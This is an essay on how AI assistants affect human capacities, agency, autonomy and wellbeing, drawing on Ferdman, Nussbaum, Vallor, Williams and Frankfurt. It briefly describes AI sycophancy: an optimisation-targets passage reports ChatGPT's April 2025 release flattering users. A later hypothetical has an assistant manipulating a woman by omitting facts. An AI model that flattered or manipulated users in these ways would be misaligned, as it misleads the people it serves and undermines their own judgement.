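# Human Capacities and Human Agency in a World Shaped by AI

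## What is meant by human capacities, agency and AI optimisation

Human capacities are the general powers people use to run their lives, such as thinking, caring for others, creating things and making an effort of will. Human agency is the ability to set aims and act on the world to reach them. Philosophers have long written about both. Artificial intelligence has given the subject a practical side, because chatbots and other AI systems now do part of the noticing, interpreting, deciding and acting that people used to do alone or with each other's help.

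Rainie and Anderson (2026) polled 1,505 US adults in May 2026 for *Human Purpose in Peril* and found that 65% had used a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) in the past week. Among users, 43% turned to one for major decisions, and 24% had used one to rehearse a personal encounter. People disagree about which human capacities are worth keeping when a machine can do the work, and why. That disagreement is hard to follow without knowing a few terms, some of which engineers and philosophers use differently.

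### Capacities and skills

A skill is a learned ability in one kind of task, while a capacity is a general power that many skills draw on. For example, reading a paper map is a skill, and a driver who always follows phone directions may lose it. Working out where one is in an unfamiliar city from incomplete evidence, and deciding what to do about it, uses the capacity to think. Someone who cannot read a map may still have plenty of that capacity.

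Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, distinguishes skills, such as basket-weaving, coding and navigating, from the core capacities to know, to create, to form meaningful relationships and to use one's willpower. Knowing includes practical wisdom as well as forming beliefs for good reasons. Ferdman gives willpower a special place because developing the other capacities is difficult and takes perseverance. The distinction matters morally because losing a skill may do no harm, since technology has always made some skills obsolete and freed time for others, whereas Ferdman thinks losing a capacity should always worry us.

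The distinction between skills and capacities is less clear than it seems. Ferdman also lists writing as a skill, yet many people work out what they think by writing. People exercise capacities only through skills, so when they lose one skill, we can conclude little about the underlying capacity until we know which other skills they still use to exercise it.

### Agency and autonomy

The standard philosophical definition of agency, which *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) repeats, is the capacity to act intentionally. That makes it sound like something one either has or lacks. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat it as a profile instead. (Chai is a computer scientist and Railton a philosopher, both at the University of Michigan.) They picture each agent as a point in a space of seven dimensions, each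 of them a matter of degree:

1. **Representation:** detecting and keeping track of the surroundings, one's own state and the behaviours open to one.
2. **Goal-directedness:** having or acquiring goals, and spending energy or thought on them.
3. **Expectation:** using the first two to estimate what each available behaviour is worth.
4. **Decision-making:** selecting a behaviour and starting it, on the strength of those estimates or some other criterion.
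5. **Planning and self-monitoring:** working out a sequence of actions over time and carrying it through.
6. **Learning:** detecting when things turn out differently from what one expected, and revising the expectation.
7. **Autonomy:** doing all of this more or less without outside control.

A sponge larva has a low agency profile. It can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place to anchor on a reef, but it cannot plan. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and switches itself on when dust builds up is roughly comparable. Chai and Railton grant both some claim to be agents, but would not grant this to a grain of sand in a current, even if it followed the same path as the larva. Humans have much more of all seven, and add memory of past episodes, logical reasoning, joint planning, self-reflection, emotion and self-regulation by norms.

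One advantage of a profile is that it can show agency rising in one respect and falling in another. Someone with a good AI assistant may understand her options far better than before but do much less of her own planning. There is then no single answer to whether AI has increased her agency.

The seventh dimension needs care because "autonomy" has two meanings. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses the engineering meaning, which is the extent to which a system is designed to run without its user's involvement. Chai and Railton's dimension is close to that. Personal autonomy means governing one's life by one's own beliefs, values and decisions, and this is usually the kind people mean when they fear losing their autonomy to AI. A woman who consults her sister, her doctor and a chatbot before an operation is not acting independently in the engineering sense, but she may still have as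 much personal autonomy as anyone, provided she weighs their advice by her own judgment. A man who acts alone on a slogan he has never thought about is independent in the engineering sense but lacks personal autonomy.

### Wellbeing

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry explains that philosophers use the word for what is good for someone in itself, not merely as a means to something else. They usually group theories of wellbeing into three kinds, and capacities have a different value under each.

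Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, a capacity is worth keeping only so far as it leads to pleasant experience, and a machine that supplied the same pleasure with less strain would leave its user no worse off. John Stuart Mill complicated this by ranking some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, as intrinsically higher than others, and these tend to need a trained mind. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. A capacity then matters if she wants to have it or needs it to get other things she wants, and someone with no wish to do her own arithmetic loses nothing by using a calculator. More careful versions discount wants that rest on ignorance, so her readiness to give up a capacity she has never properly tried would count for less. Objective list theorists think some things are good for people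 whether or not they enjoy or want them. Knowledge and friendship are the usual examples, and some add autonomy. On this view, using a capacity can be good in itself. Perfectionists, including Ferdman, explain that such things are good because they develop human nature. Critics find it elitist to tell people that something they neither like nor want is good for them, and one reply is to count the items on the list only when the person also enjoys or wants them.

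Two people can therefore agree on every fact about what a chatbot did for someone and still disagree about whether she lost anything.

### Optimisation targets

An optimisation target is the measured quantity that developers build or train a system to raise. In training, the system produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. These steps repeat many times. The score usually stands in for something the developer cares about but cannot measure directly, such as whether the product is useful. If flattering people or hurrying them along scores well, the system can learn to do so without anyone instructing it to.

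Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by time spent, clicks and return visits. User approval is whether people like a particular answer, which a company can measure through thumbs-up buttons or by asking raters which of two replies they prefer. Much of chatbots' manner comes from training on such ratings, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Efficiency is measured by the time or money needed to finish a task. A product may combine all three aims, but they can conflict. A quick, complete answer is efficient but reduces engagement because it ends the visit. A blunt correction might save the user a week's work and still get a thumbs-down.

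The best-known failure comes from optimising for users' approval. Chai and Railton recount that OpenAI withdrew a new release of ChatGPT in April 2025 after a change apparently meant to make its replies more agreeable and supportive had made them less useful and increasingly sycophantic. Sycophantic replies tend to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

### The brother's message

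Suppose a woman has missed her father's birthday lunch. Late on a Sunday night, her brother messages her that she only turns up when it suits her. The message hurts, and she has a chatbot open on the same phone.

Awareness is the first capacity involved. She may or may not notice that she is angry, that she has already started typing, or that her brother wrote at eleven at night. Awareness also includes noticing what is steering her attention. If she pasted his message into the chatbot and its answer began "This sounds really unfair", that line is now shaping how she sees him.

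Then she has to interpret the message. It could be an insult, or a complaint from a man worn out from months of looking after their father alone. She has decades of evidence about him, while the chatbot has only the text she pasted and the account of the background she wrote while angry.

Intention is settling on an aim and a plan, for reasons a person could give if asked. Someone deciding how to answer a message might want to defend herself, apologise, or wait until morning and ring the sender. The first two aims call for different replies, and the third calls for no reply that night.

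Autonomy concerns whether the aim is really hers. If the chatbot suggests that she set a boundary and she does, it hardly matters where the idea came from, provided she has thought about it and stands by it. But she may have picked up from the draft a view of what brothers and sisters owe each other that she would reject when calmer. In that case she has acted on values that are not her own and may not be anyone's.

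The chatbot could take over very little of this or nearly all of it. It could soften the tone of a reply she has written, which replaces a bit of skill. It could write the whole reply to suit an aim she gives it. It could tell her what her brother meant, or suggest the aim. An AI agent with access to her messages could detect his text, classify it and answer before she saw it. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025) distinguishes agency, which is starting something intentionally, from control, which is the means of carrying it out. If she decides to apologise and lets the chatbot find the words, she keeps her agency but gives up some control.

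*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that keeping the final choice over whether to use an AI-made text does not by itself give a person control over the action. Pressing "send" herself is therefore not enough to give her that control. The example suggests one reason, which is that by the time she is choosing between polished drafts, ringing him in the morning is no longer among the options on the screen.

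The same chatbot could also help her do these things better. It could ask what she wants from the exchange, or point out that he might be tired. This would give her more to notice and interpret, while leaving the decision to her.

The optimisation target partly determines which of these she gets. A system trained for engagement scores well if she stays to talk about the quarrel and comes back the next day to talk about it more. One trained for approval scores well if she likes the draft, and she may well prefer one that takes her side. One trained for efficiency scores well if the reply is sent within two minutes. A good reply could do well on all three targets, but none of them measures the brother's reaction.

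### What experts and the public expect by 2035

Many people think that much more than family quarrels is at stake. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina asked technology experts how AI would affect 12 human traits by 2035. It reported answers from 301 of them (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2025). More experts expected change mostly for the worse than mostly for the better on nine traits, and the reverse was true for the other three. In July 2025 the centre put the same questions to 1,005 US adults, and its *Methodology and topline findings* (2025) gives their answers. The table leaves out those who expected an even balance or little change, and those who did not know.

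| Trait | Experts: worse / better | US adults: worse / better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking deeply about complex concepts | 50% / 21% | 53% / 14% |
| Social and emotional intelligence | 50% / 14% | 55% / 9% |
| Confidence in one's native abilities | 48% / 16% | 43% / 17% |
| Trust in shared values and norms | 48% / 10% | 41% / 9% |
| Mental wellbeing | 45% / 14% | 42% / 12% |
| Empathy and moral judgement | 45% / 12% | 49% / 8% |
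| Individual agency | 44% / 29% | 49% / 11% |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 39% / 18% | 42% / 9% |
| Metacognition (thinking about one's thinking) | 36% / 27% | 53% / 10% |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 29% / 42% | 38% / 24% |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 30% / 40% | 48% / 16% |
| Innovative thinking and creativity | 30% / 39% | 45% / 17% |

The centre overstates its findings when it writes in its summary that "most" experts expect harm in the nine areas. No more than 50% expected harm to any one trait, and the experts were fairly evenly split on metacognition. Of the nine, agency drew the most optimists. The public was more pessimistic and leaned towards expecting harm on all 12 traits, including the three on which the experts were hopeful.

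These are forecasts and opinions rather than measurements of anyone's empathy or reasoning. Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* acknowledges that the canvass was non-scientific and the sample was not random, so the expert figures do not represent expert opinion in general. The public survey did use a random sample, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, so it is decent evidence of what Americans feared in 2025.

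Many people who use AI think it has been good for them. In the May 2026 poll by Rainie and Anderson, 42% of users said that AI had improved their own critical thinking and 8% said it had got worse, although 55% of adults were not confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically. In the same poll, 39% of users said they were growing too dependent on chatbots for answers. MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026) reports that 79% of 1,025 Americans felt AI had been a good influence on their lives overall. Self-reports are especially weak evidence about judgement, because people whose critical thinking had declined would be relying on it to rate themselves. Users may also be right about themselves and too pessimistic about everyone else. Finding out would require testing what people can do with and without a chatbot.

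## The view that developing human capacities is part of a good life

Such a test would show whether people can still manage without a chatbot, but not why that matters when one is nearly always available. One practical reason is that machines fail, and somebody has to notice and take over. Perfectionists make the more ambitious claim that using one's capacities well is part of a good life. In their view, a woman who lets her capacities decline has lost something even if her machines never fail and she never minds the loss.

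### The summit and the helicopter

Ferdman supports this with an example perfectionists have used for decades. Two people reach the summit of Everest, one by climbing and the other by helicopter. They enjoy the same view, but Ferdman thinks the value of being there comes from competently using all the capacities the climb required, and the passenger used none of them.

The general argument is that some things, such as knowledge, beauty, morality and friendship, are good in themselves, and that people attain them partly through the very act of using their capacities. For example, nobody can have a friendship that someone else conducts for her. On this view, capacities are therefore good in themselves too, and a person whose capacities remain undeveloped has a worse life to that extent.

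A sceptic could reply that the climber got more out of the trip, such as fitness, pride and a better story. To answer this, perfectionists need a case in which the useful results are equal. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) offers one in *The Future of Military Virtue*. Suppose machines could make every beautiful and useful object we want. Vallor thinks it would still be sad if no human being could make them any more. Many people share that reaction, though it proves little by itself. A hedonist can say that we learned to admire abilities because they were nearly always useful, and that we keep admiring them even when we imagine cases where they are not. But this kind of explanation could also be used against hedonism, since our liking for pleasure presumably arose because it was useful too.

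The Everest example applies more narrowly than it first seems. If the purpose of reaching the summit is to bring down an injured climber, the helicopter is better and nobody regrets the missed ascent. In *Offloading Ourselves*, the founding document of an AI ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Brian Boyd distinguishes thinking that matters only for its result from thinking in which the process matters too. He contrasts Mark Zuckerberg, who told investors in 2025 that people without AI glasses would probably be at a cognitive disadvantage, with Frederick Douglass, who in 1894 praised education for ennobling the mind. Boyd takes Zuckerberg to value knowledge as a means and Douglass to value it for its own sake. This simplifies Douglass's view a little, because he also called education a means to freedom. Most thinking has both kinds of value, in different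 proportions. A tax return matters almost entirely for its result, and Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, would gladly leave it to a machine. Much of the point of writing a eulogy for one's father is having to think about him.

### How people acquire a capacity

Ferdman defines her four core capacities broadly. The epistemic capacity, or capacity to know, also includes doing the right thing in the right way for the right reason. The social capacity covers morality as well as friendship and love. Creativity means combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, without relying on luck or a mechanical procedure.

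All three take perseverance, so they depend on the fourth capacity, the will. Someone who gives up whenever an argument gets difficult will not learn to reason well, and someone who avoids every awkward conversation will not become a good friend. If people also strengthen the will by using it, as Ferdman thinks, a tool that removes difficulty from a task affects more than the skill that task exercises. A student who gets a chatbot to write an essay misses practice at writing and at continuing when she would rather stop.

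Ferdman models capacities on skills to explain how people develop them. A skilled person controls what she does, meaning she starts it herself and adjusts it as she goes, whereas a habit is a response to a trigger. People gain this control slowly, through repeated attempts and failures, and usually with others. A good mentor teaches a novice how to do something and why it is worth doing well, and in time the novice sees its value for herself.

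This is why Ferdman thinks telling individuals to try harder is no use. A person who has only ever done something shallowly has not learned what is valuable about doing it well, so she has little reason to go further. When enough people are in that position, the next generation has few teachers and hears little praise for the skill. Ferdman borrows a phrase to say that people would have to be "virtuous superheroes" to keep up a capacity in such a society.

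Her claim that this learning needs physical company is less convincing. She allows that people might come to share the value of a skill entirely online, though with more difficulty. Boyd mentions gardeners, tinkerers and builders who pass on their practices through YouTube, which suggests that for some skills this is not very difficult.

### Hostile environments and the AI assistant

Surroundings invite some actions and discourage others, as a library invites reading. Ferdman calls an environment capacity-hostile when it offers few invitations to use one's capacities, and does so persistently enough that people stop looking for other opportunities. A washing machine does not make a home capacity-hostile, because it removes drudgery and leaves the rest of life much as it was. Ferdman worries more about the combined effect of software taking over writing, searching, planning, navigating, deciding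 and entertainment all at once. She also thinks a good environment has to encourage people to use their opportunities, since they may otherwise never take them up.

Ferdman's main case is the artificial personal assistant, a chatbot that helps run its user's life. She draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that a plan settles what one will do and coordinates it with one's other aims and with other people. A user who asks an assistant how to find a partner, choose a career or fill a free hour can leave both tasks to it. Ferdman says the user then becomes a follower of plans rather than a maker of them, which she considers a loss even if the plan is good and fits the user's values. If the plan fails, the user can blame the assistant and learn nothing. A user who would otherwise have asked a friend also misses the trust that grows from asking for and giving advice. And a good mentor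 steps back once the pupil can manage, whereas an assistant remains available for every decision.

Ferdman accepts that using an assistant for a daily schedule, or as a sounding board, does not have to be harmful. She also does not object if people spend the time saved on activities that use the same capacities. An assistant could even help if its designers made it a temporary aid that taught people to plan and then directed them back to other people.

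This argument is weak where it depends on who starts the activity. A woman who asks an assistant for a plan to change careers has started the activity herself. A man who changes careers because his sister suggested it over dinner was responding to a trigger, but her suggestion didn't make his environment hostile. Ferdman's own example, the scheduling app Sunsama, prompts users every morning to set priorities and connect their tasks to larger goals, which looks like practice in planning. Her case is stronger when it rests on what people do after they get a suggestion. If they question it, change it and notice when it goes wrong, they are still exercising the control she values, wherever the idea came from.

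### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum arrives at a longer list by asking what a just government must secure for everyone. *Creating Capabilities* (Nussbaum, 2011) defines a capability as a real opportunity to do or be something. It consists of a trained ability, which is close to what "capacity" means here, and circumstances in which the person can use it. Someone who has learned to argue about politics but lives under censorship has only the ability.

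Nussbaum thinks a life worthy of human dignity needs an ample minimum of ten capabilities:

1. Life: being able to live to a normal age.
2. Bodily health: including food, shelter and reproductive health.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, being safe from violence, and having choices about sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using a mind that education has developed, with freedom of expression and worship.
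5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve, and feel gratitude and justified anger.
6. Practical reason: working out what a good life is and how to lead one.
7. Affiliation: living with others, and having their respect.
8. Other species: living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: being able to laugh and enjoy recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, holding property, and working on equal terms with others.

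Plenty of one good cannot make up for too little of another. Money and comfort do not compensate a person whose government has taken away her freedom of religion.

Of Nussbaum's ten capabilities, practical reason is the closest to what Ferdman fears people will hand over to their AI assistants. A person who has it can form her own idea of what is good and think critically about how to plan her life around it. Nussbaum says protecting this capability requires liberty of conscience. She also includes it in the tenth capability, because she thinks people should be able to use it at work. An employee who only approves what software has decided may have a safe, well-paid job and still lack that opportunity.

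Affiliation has two parts. The first is the ability to live with other people and show concern for them, which includes imagining another person's situation. The woman whose brother sent her an angry message used this ability if she considered how tired he might be. The second is having the social conditions for self-respect, including protection from humiliation and discrimination. Ferdman's four capacities leave out these conditions, which personal development cannot provide because they depend on how other people and institutions behave.

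Nussbaum also differs from Ferdman in wanting governments to secure capabilities for adults but leave it to them whether to use them. She borrows an example from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, in which a fasting person and a starving person both go without food, but only the fasting person could eat. By the same reasoning, an adult who lets an AI assistant plan her weeks has lost nothing that justice protects, so long as she could do it herself. But Nussbaum also observes that people usually acquire abilities by using them and may lose them if they have no chance to. Someone who leaves her planning to an assistant for ten years may therefore lose the ability to plan without ever having decided to give it up. Nussbaum makes an exception for children, saying that schools may require them to use their abilities because their capabilities as adults depend on it.

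### Who chooses the list?

Perfectionists traditionally appeal to human nature, but human nature includes a capacity for cruelty. Nussbaum points out that nobody would call a child stunted because her upbringing had starved that capacity. We also wouldn't pity a child who never learned to whistle "Yankee Doodle" while standing on her head. We can learn from human nature what people could develop, but we still have to judge what is worth developing. Ferdman can exclude cruelty because she ties capacities to goods such as knowledge and friendship. This is a fair reply, but it means that she relies on those goods, rather than human nature, to determine which capacities are worth developing, and somebody has to choose the goods.

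Sen, who began the capability approach, declines to fix a list of capabilities. He often gives health, education and political liberty as examples, but he thinks people should choose the list through public reasoning. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, objects that this leaves a theory of justice without definite content, because anyone who wants to call a society unjust has to say which freedoms matter. She reports that Sen answered her in a public discussion in 2001 by saying that freedom is always good in itself, although people can use it badly, just as male strength is good although some men use it to beat women. Nussbaum replies that some freedoms are inherently unjust, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race, and others are trivial, such as the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet.

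She does not think demand can settle this. Motorcyclists might pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. She adds, following Sen, that people who live under unjust conditions often adjust their wishes to fit those conditions. If she is right, a capacity is not necessarily worth little just because people readily give it up for convenience.

A philosopher could use that reasoning to overrule anybody, and Nussbaum tries to guard against this. She words the list abstractly so that each country can fill in the details. She also lets people decline to use what the list protects. The Amish, for example, think it wrong to take part in politics, but they can support everyone's right to vote. She regards the list as grounds for persuading other countries, and would reserve sanctions or force for grave crimes against humanity. This leaves open whether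 a state may enforce such a list on its own citizens.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, Sen holds that no list of capabilities is complete because it should always be open to revision, and Nussbaum says her list is open too. They disagree about whether to propose a list before public debate and judge the result by it. *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* (Jansson, 2015) argues that Sen himself cannot avoid deciding what is valuable before the debate, since he treats deliberation as valuable before anyone has deliberated about it. *Sen is not a capability theorist* (Baujard and Gilardone, 2015) defends him by denying that his idea of justice is a theory of capabilities. If this is right, his idea of justice is not incomplete for lacking a list.

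Nussbaum has the stronger argument when the aim is to identify injustice, because that requires some standard. But her ten capabilities, or Ferdman's four capacities, may not be the right ones. Ferdman includes the will, which Nussbaum does not list, while Nussbaum includes play and concern for nature. Practical reason has the most secure place, because people need it to criticise and revise any list, including one decided by the public, as Sen would prefer. Giving it this place is not neutral, since some people would rather rely on tradition or religious authority, but those who want to debate the matter have already accepted practical reason.

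### Moral deskilling

Moral deskilling happens when people become less skilled at making moral decisions because they lack practice. Vallor developed the idea from sociologists' studies of factory workers whose skills had been made redundant by machines. She applies it to soldiers, but the same reasoning applies to other people.

Following Aristotle, Vallor treats virtues as settled traits of character that people build by practice. An honest person knows when, how and to whom to tell the truth. This knowledge is a moral skill, and it is necessary for virtue because a person with the best intentions and no moral skill will often do the wrong thing. It isn't sufficient, since someone might use it unreliably or for selfish reasons.

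Suppose that weapons choose their own targets and a human supervisor can only veto their choices. The supervisor may have a fraction of a second to decide while watching dozens or hundreds of machines. Vallor asks how anyone would become fit for this job. A supervisor's judgment is worth heeding only if they have made many similar decisions and learned from their mistakes. The first supervisors might have gained this experience as soldiers, but their successors would not.

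Vallor has another argument that, unlike this one, does not depend on machines needing correction. She grants, for the sake of argument, that robots will come to make these decisions with fewer errors than the best-trained soldiers, and without anger or fear. She still thinks humanity would lose something valuable, and that the loss would be much greater than if nobody could make beautiful objects. She adds that ideals of military virtue restrain soldiers and help civilians to welcome them home. These benefits support her argument less than they seem to, because they matter most when human beings do the killing. That leaves the perfectionist argument that it is good for people to be able to judge such things well.

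Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, disputes the assumption that soldiers learn military virtue only in war. He uses one of Vallor's own examples, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson, who landed between American troops and fleeing Vietnamese civilians to protect them during the 1968 My Lai massacre. Hovd notes that Thompson grew up in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and that he had been a boy scout and active in his church. He argues that most soldiers see too little combat for it to form their character, so they must bring moral skill with them. If only war could teach that skill, civilians would also have no standing to judge their own army. Hovd thinks technology is more likely to cause deskilling by changing what military institutions can do. Rebera and Wood (2025) add that drone pilots in Ukraine have shown that martial virtues still matter, which counts against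 the idea that distance from the battlefield destroys them but is weaker evidence about people who no longer make the decisions.

Hovd's objection succeeds against the claim that automating one profession would leave its members without moral skill. But it relies on people getting plenty of practice elsewhere, and Ferdman worries that AI will reduce the practice they get in every part of life at once. Thompson's moral education took place in a family, a scout troop and a church. Whether someone growing up now gets as much practice depends on how many apologies, quarrels and hard choices she works through herself.

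### Impairment

Perfectionists hold that developed capacities are part of a good life, which seems to imply that people with severe cognitive disabilities have worse lives. Many people find this implication offensive and think it is false of people they know.

Nussbaum replies that what people are entitled to does not depend on how much they can do. Everyone should reach the same minimum, so those who need more help should get more of it. She cites the court cases that opened American public schools to children with cognitive disabilities. The deciding issue was dignity, even though many of these children might have been content without an education. Nussbaum agrees that a school fails a child with Down's syndrome if it does not develop her mind. If a person cannot make a choice even with help, a surrogate may make it for her, for example by voting on her behalf. Nussbaum excludes only people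 with no capacity for active striving, such as those in a permanent vegetative state.

This works as an account of what governments owe people. It does not answer the charge against perfectionism, because perfectionists make general claims about how well people's lives go and Nussbaum declines to. Perfectionists could measure each person against her own potential. A young man who learns after months of effort to take the bus alone may be developing his capacities more fully than a professor who has made little effort for years. But on that measure, a stroke that permanently reduced the professor's potential would not make her life any worse, which is hard to believe. A better reply is that capacities are one good among several. Someone with less of this good but more friendship or joy may have a better life as a whole than the professor. Perfectionists who treat capacities as the whole of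 wellbeing cannot say this, and I see no equally good reply for them.

Disability also complicates the idea of a hostile environment. A chatbot that drafts letters may keep one man from practising a skill he could learn, and give another, whose aphasia makes writing nearly impossible, his first chance in years to deal with his own affairs. Ferdman's question about what a tool does to people's capacities therefore needs separate answers for different users.

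### Navigation and critical thinking

Under Ferdman's distinction, navigation is only a skill, while critical thinking is part of the epistemic capacity. But this classification alone doesn't explain why losing one should matter and losing the other should not, particularly since Vallor also regrets the loss of craft skills.

Losing critical thinking differs from losing the ability to navigate because people need critical thinking to detect their other losses. A driver who cannot read a map knows when she is lost, but someone who has become bad at judging arguments may not know it, and will be worse at telling when a chatbot has misled her. The driver can also still practise spatial thinking when she arranges furniture or plays football, whereas a person who stopped weighing reasons altogether would have no obvious other way to practise critical thinking. These replies succeed, but they imply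 that losing navigation is harmless only for someone who still uses the same abilities elsewhere. Experiments are needed to find out how often that is true.

In *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, Brian Patrick Green suggests that people could rely on their own judgement for the hardest moral decisions. He compares this to flying, where pilots leave the uneventful parts to the autopilot but stay in practice by handling takeoff and landing, which need the most skill. Ferdman draws the opposite conclusion, citing the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 warning that people who handle only the exceptions lose the routine practice that prepares them for exceptions. Ferdman's point seems right for moral and practical judgement. Pilots take off on every flight, but someone may have to decide whether to report a colleague or move a parent into care only once or twice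 in a lifetime, and can practise only on smaller decisions.

There is some evidence that people can recover abilities they have handed over to technology. In her essay on superhuman AI, Vallor recalls the philosopher Albert Borgmann's observation that cooking revived as a creative and social practice after the microwave arrived. But it revived among people who remembered good food or knew someone who could make it. In his response to Elon University's canvass, the philosopher Charles Ess fears a society that has forgotten, or never learned, what pursuing autonomy was about. The loss of a general capacity is therefore more serious for children than for adults, who at least have earlier experience to return to.

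## The view that people must govern their own attention, values and actions

A person can lose control of her life without losing any capacity. Suppose an AI assistant persuades a woman to sell her house by leaving out half the facts. She can reason, plan and make an effort as well as before. Something has still gone wrong, and many philosophers would say the problem is that something other than her own judgement steered her. In their view, we should protect self-government. People should direct their own attention, judge for themselves what matters, know what they are doing and why, and act on their own values.

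John Stuart Mill gave this view its best-known image in *On Liberty* (1859), where he compared human nature to "a tree, which requires to grow and develop itself on all sides", rather than a machine built after a model. Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds people who build AI for human flourishing, applies the image to AI in *The Model and the Tree*. Developers who optimise a system have to specify the result they want in advance, and the user becomes what the system works on. The institute argues that this could not produce a good life even if the target were the user's own flourishing, because directing one's own growth is part of flourishing. If a machine made all the right choices for someone, her life might be pleasant, but it would not be her own because she would not have directed it.

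Mill's comparison of human nature to a tree is slightly misleading, since trees do not choose how to grow. People have many conflicting inclinations, and Mill wanted them to choose among these for themselves. The rest of the view concerns what that choice involves.

### Three levels of attention

Nobody can govern what she does not notice. Williams (2018), in *Stand out of our Light*, argues that we understand distraction too narrowly, as whatever interrupts the task in hand. Williams, a philosopher who used to work at Google, sets out a broader account in the chapter *The Citizen is the Product*, where he describes attention as three lights:

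- The spotlight is attention to the present task, which enables people to do what they want to do.
- The starlight is the ability to steer by one's higher goals and values, which enables people to be who they want to be.
- The daylight is the set of abilities, such as reflection and reasoning, with which people decide on their goals and values to begin with.

Someone loses the spotlight when he sits down to work and finds, forty-five minutes later, that he has been watching videos of dogs running in their sleep. Williams noticed his own starlight fading when he began writing social media posts to collect "likes" for their own sake and forgot why he wanted to talk to the people reading them. Notifications reduce daylight when they fill the small gaps in the day in which a person might have thought about her priorities. Williams considers this the most serious loss because it is so hard to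 detect. A person can notice that her habits have drifted away from her values only if she still reflects on those values.

Williams offers the three lights as a heuristic and makes no scientific claim for them. His evidence is weakest on daylight. He cites a Hewlett-Packard study in which distractions lowered office workers' IQ scores by 10 points, but people who score lower while distracted have not lost the ability to reflect. He also reports that users check their phones about 150 times a day, but this reduces reflection only if they would otherwise have spent those moments reflecting.

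His distinctions are still useful for thinking about chatbots, though he was not writing about them. The woman whose brother sent her an angry message may give the quarrel her full attention for an hour while a chatbot helps her with the reply. She is not distracted in the ordinary sense, but she may have lost sight of the kind of sister she wants to be, and measuring her time on the app would not reveal that.

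### Judging one's own desires

Once she notices that she wants to hurt her brother, she still has to decide what to think of that desire. Charles Taylor's *What is human agency?* (1985) starts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's observation that people have desires about their desires, which Frankfurt called second-order desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish she did not want it.

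Taylor thought that people evaluate their desires in two ways. In weak evaluation, they consider only which desire they feel more strongly, or how to satisfy both. In strong evaluation, they judge whether a desire is worthy, in terms such as noble and base. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, explains the difference with the example of a man on a beach. He chooses vanilla ice cream over strawberry simply because he feels like it. If he sees a child drowning, he drops the ice cream because he thinks saving a life is worth more. He could stop liking vanilla without giving it a thought, but if he stopped caring about drowning children, he could not dismiss that as a change of taste.

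People also apply this kind of evaluation to emotions, motives and whole ways of living. Taylor came to hold that the standards they use do not depend on their own desires or choices, so a person can be mistaken about what is worthwhile. Many philosophers reject this because they think human beings create such standards. They can still accept the distinction between the two kinds of evaluation since, whichever theory is true, the man on the beach would be horrified to find himself indifferent.

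Strong evaluation makes interpretation part of self-government, because people often judge a situation in the words they use to describe it. If the woman calls her brother's message "controlling", she has already half decided what he deserves, whereas "exhausted" would have led her to a different judgement. A chatbot that suggests the word therefore supplies part of the judgement. A recommender system that learns only from clicks can rank her desires by strength but not by worth, because it has no record of whether she was ashamed of what she clicked on.

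### Knowing why one is acting

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional when the question "Why?", as a request for the agent's reasons, applies to it. An agent normally knows what she is doing and why without having to watch herself. Anscombe called this practical knowledge.

Zhang and Varshney (2025), in *Conceptualizing Agency*, apply the idea to AI tools. They imagine a man drawing a robot. He knows that he is moving his pencil to draw it, and that he is drawing it to express his enthusiasm for the subject. Then he has an AI tool draw the arm. When someone asks why he shaded it that way, he can only answer that the AI rendered it that way. A technical explanation might not help him, because even a complete account of the computation may contain nothing he would recognise as a reason for shading an arm.

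People often act without knowing the whole plan. A sailor in a storm hauls on a rope without knowing the captain's route, but he can explain his action by what the ship is doing, and the captain can explain the rest. Zhang and Varshney call this epistemic deferment. They argue that nobody can defer to an AI system in this way, because it has no consciousness and so cannot share an aim with anyone.

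The example does not show that consciousness matters this much. The sailor's action makes sense because somebody who knows the purpose gave the order and he has reason to trust that person. Zhang and Varshney do not show why that requires consciousness, and they leave for future work the question of whether an AI system could be a genuine partner. The man with the drawing may also know quite well that he is trying out different shadings until one looks right, which is how photographers work too.

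Their account is more convincing when someone has to answer for what she did. Suppose the woman sends a reply that the chatbot wrote, and her brother rings to ask what she meant by saying that he keeps score. If she has to scroll up to find out, she is reading her own message as a stranger would. When the sailor cannot explain an order, he can refer the question to his captain, but the woman cannot refer her brother to anyone, because nobody meant anything by the remark.

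### Endorsing one's own desires

A person can know exactly what she is doing and why, yet act on a desire she rejects. Frankfurt's example is a drug addict who hates his addiction. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that, for Frankfurt, someone is a person because he has second-order volitions, which are wishes that a particular desire move him to act. The unwilling addict has such a wish but acts against it. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who does not care which of his desires moves him to act.

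On this account, a desire is someone's own if she wholeheartedly wants it to move her to act. An advantage of this account is that people can take ideas from anywhere, including a chatbot, and still be autonomous.

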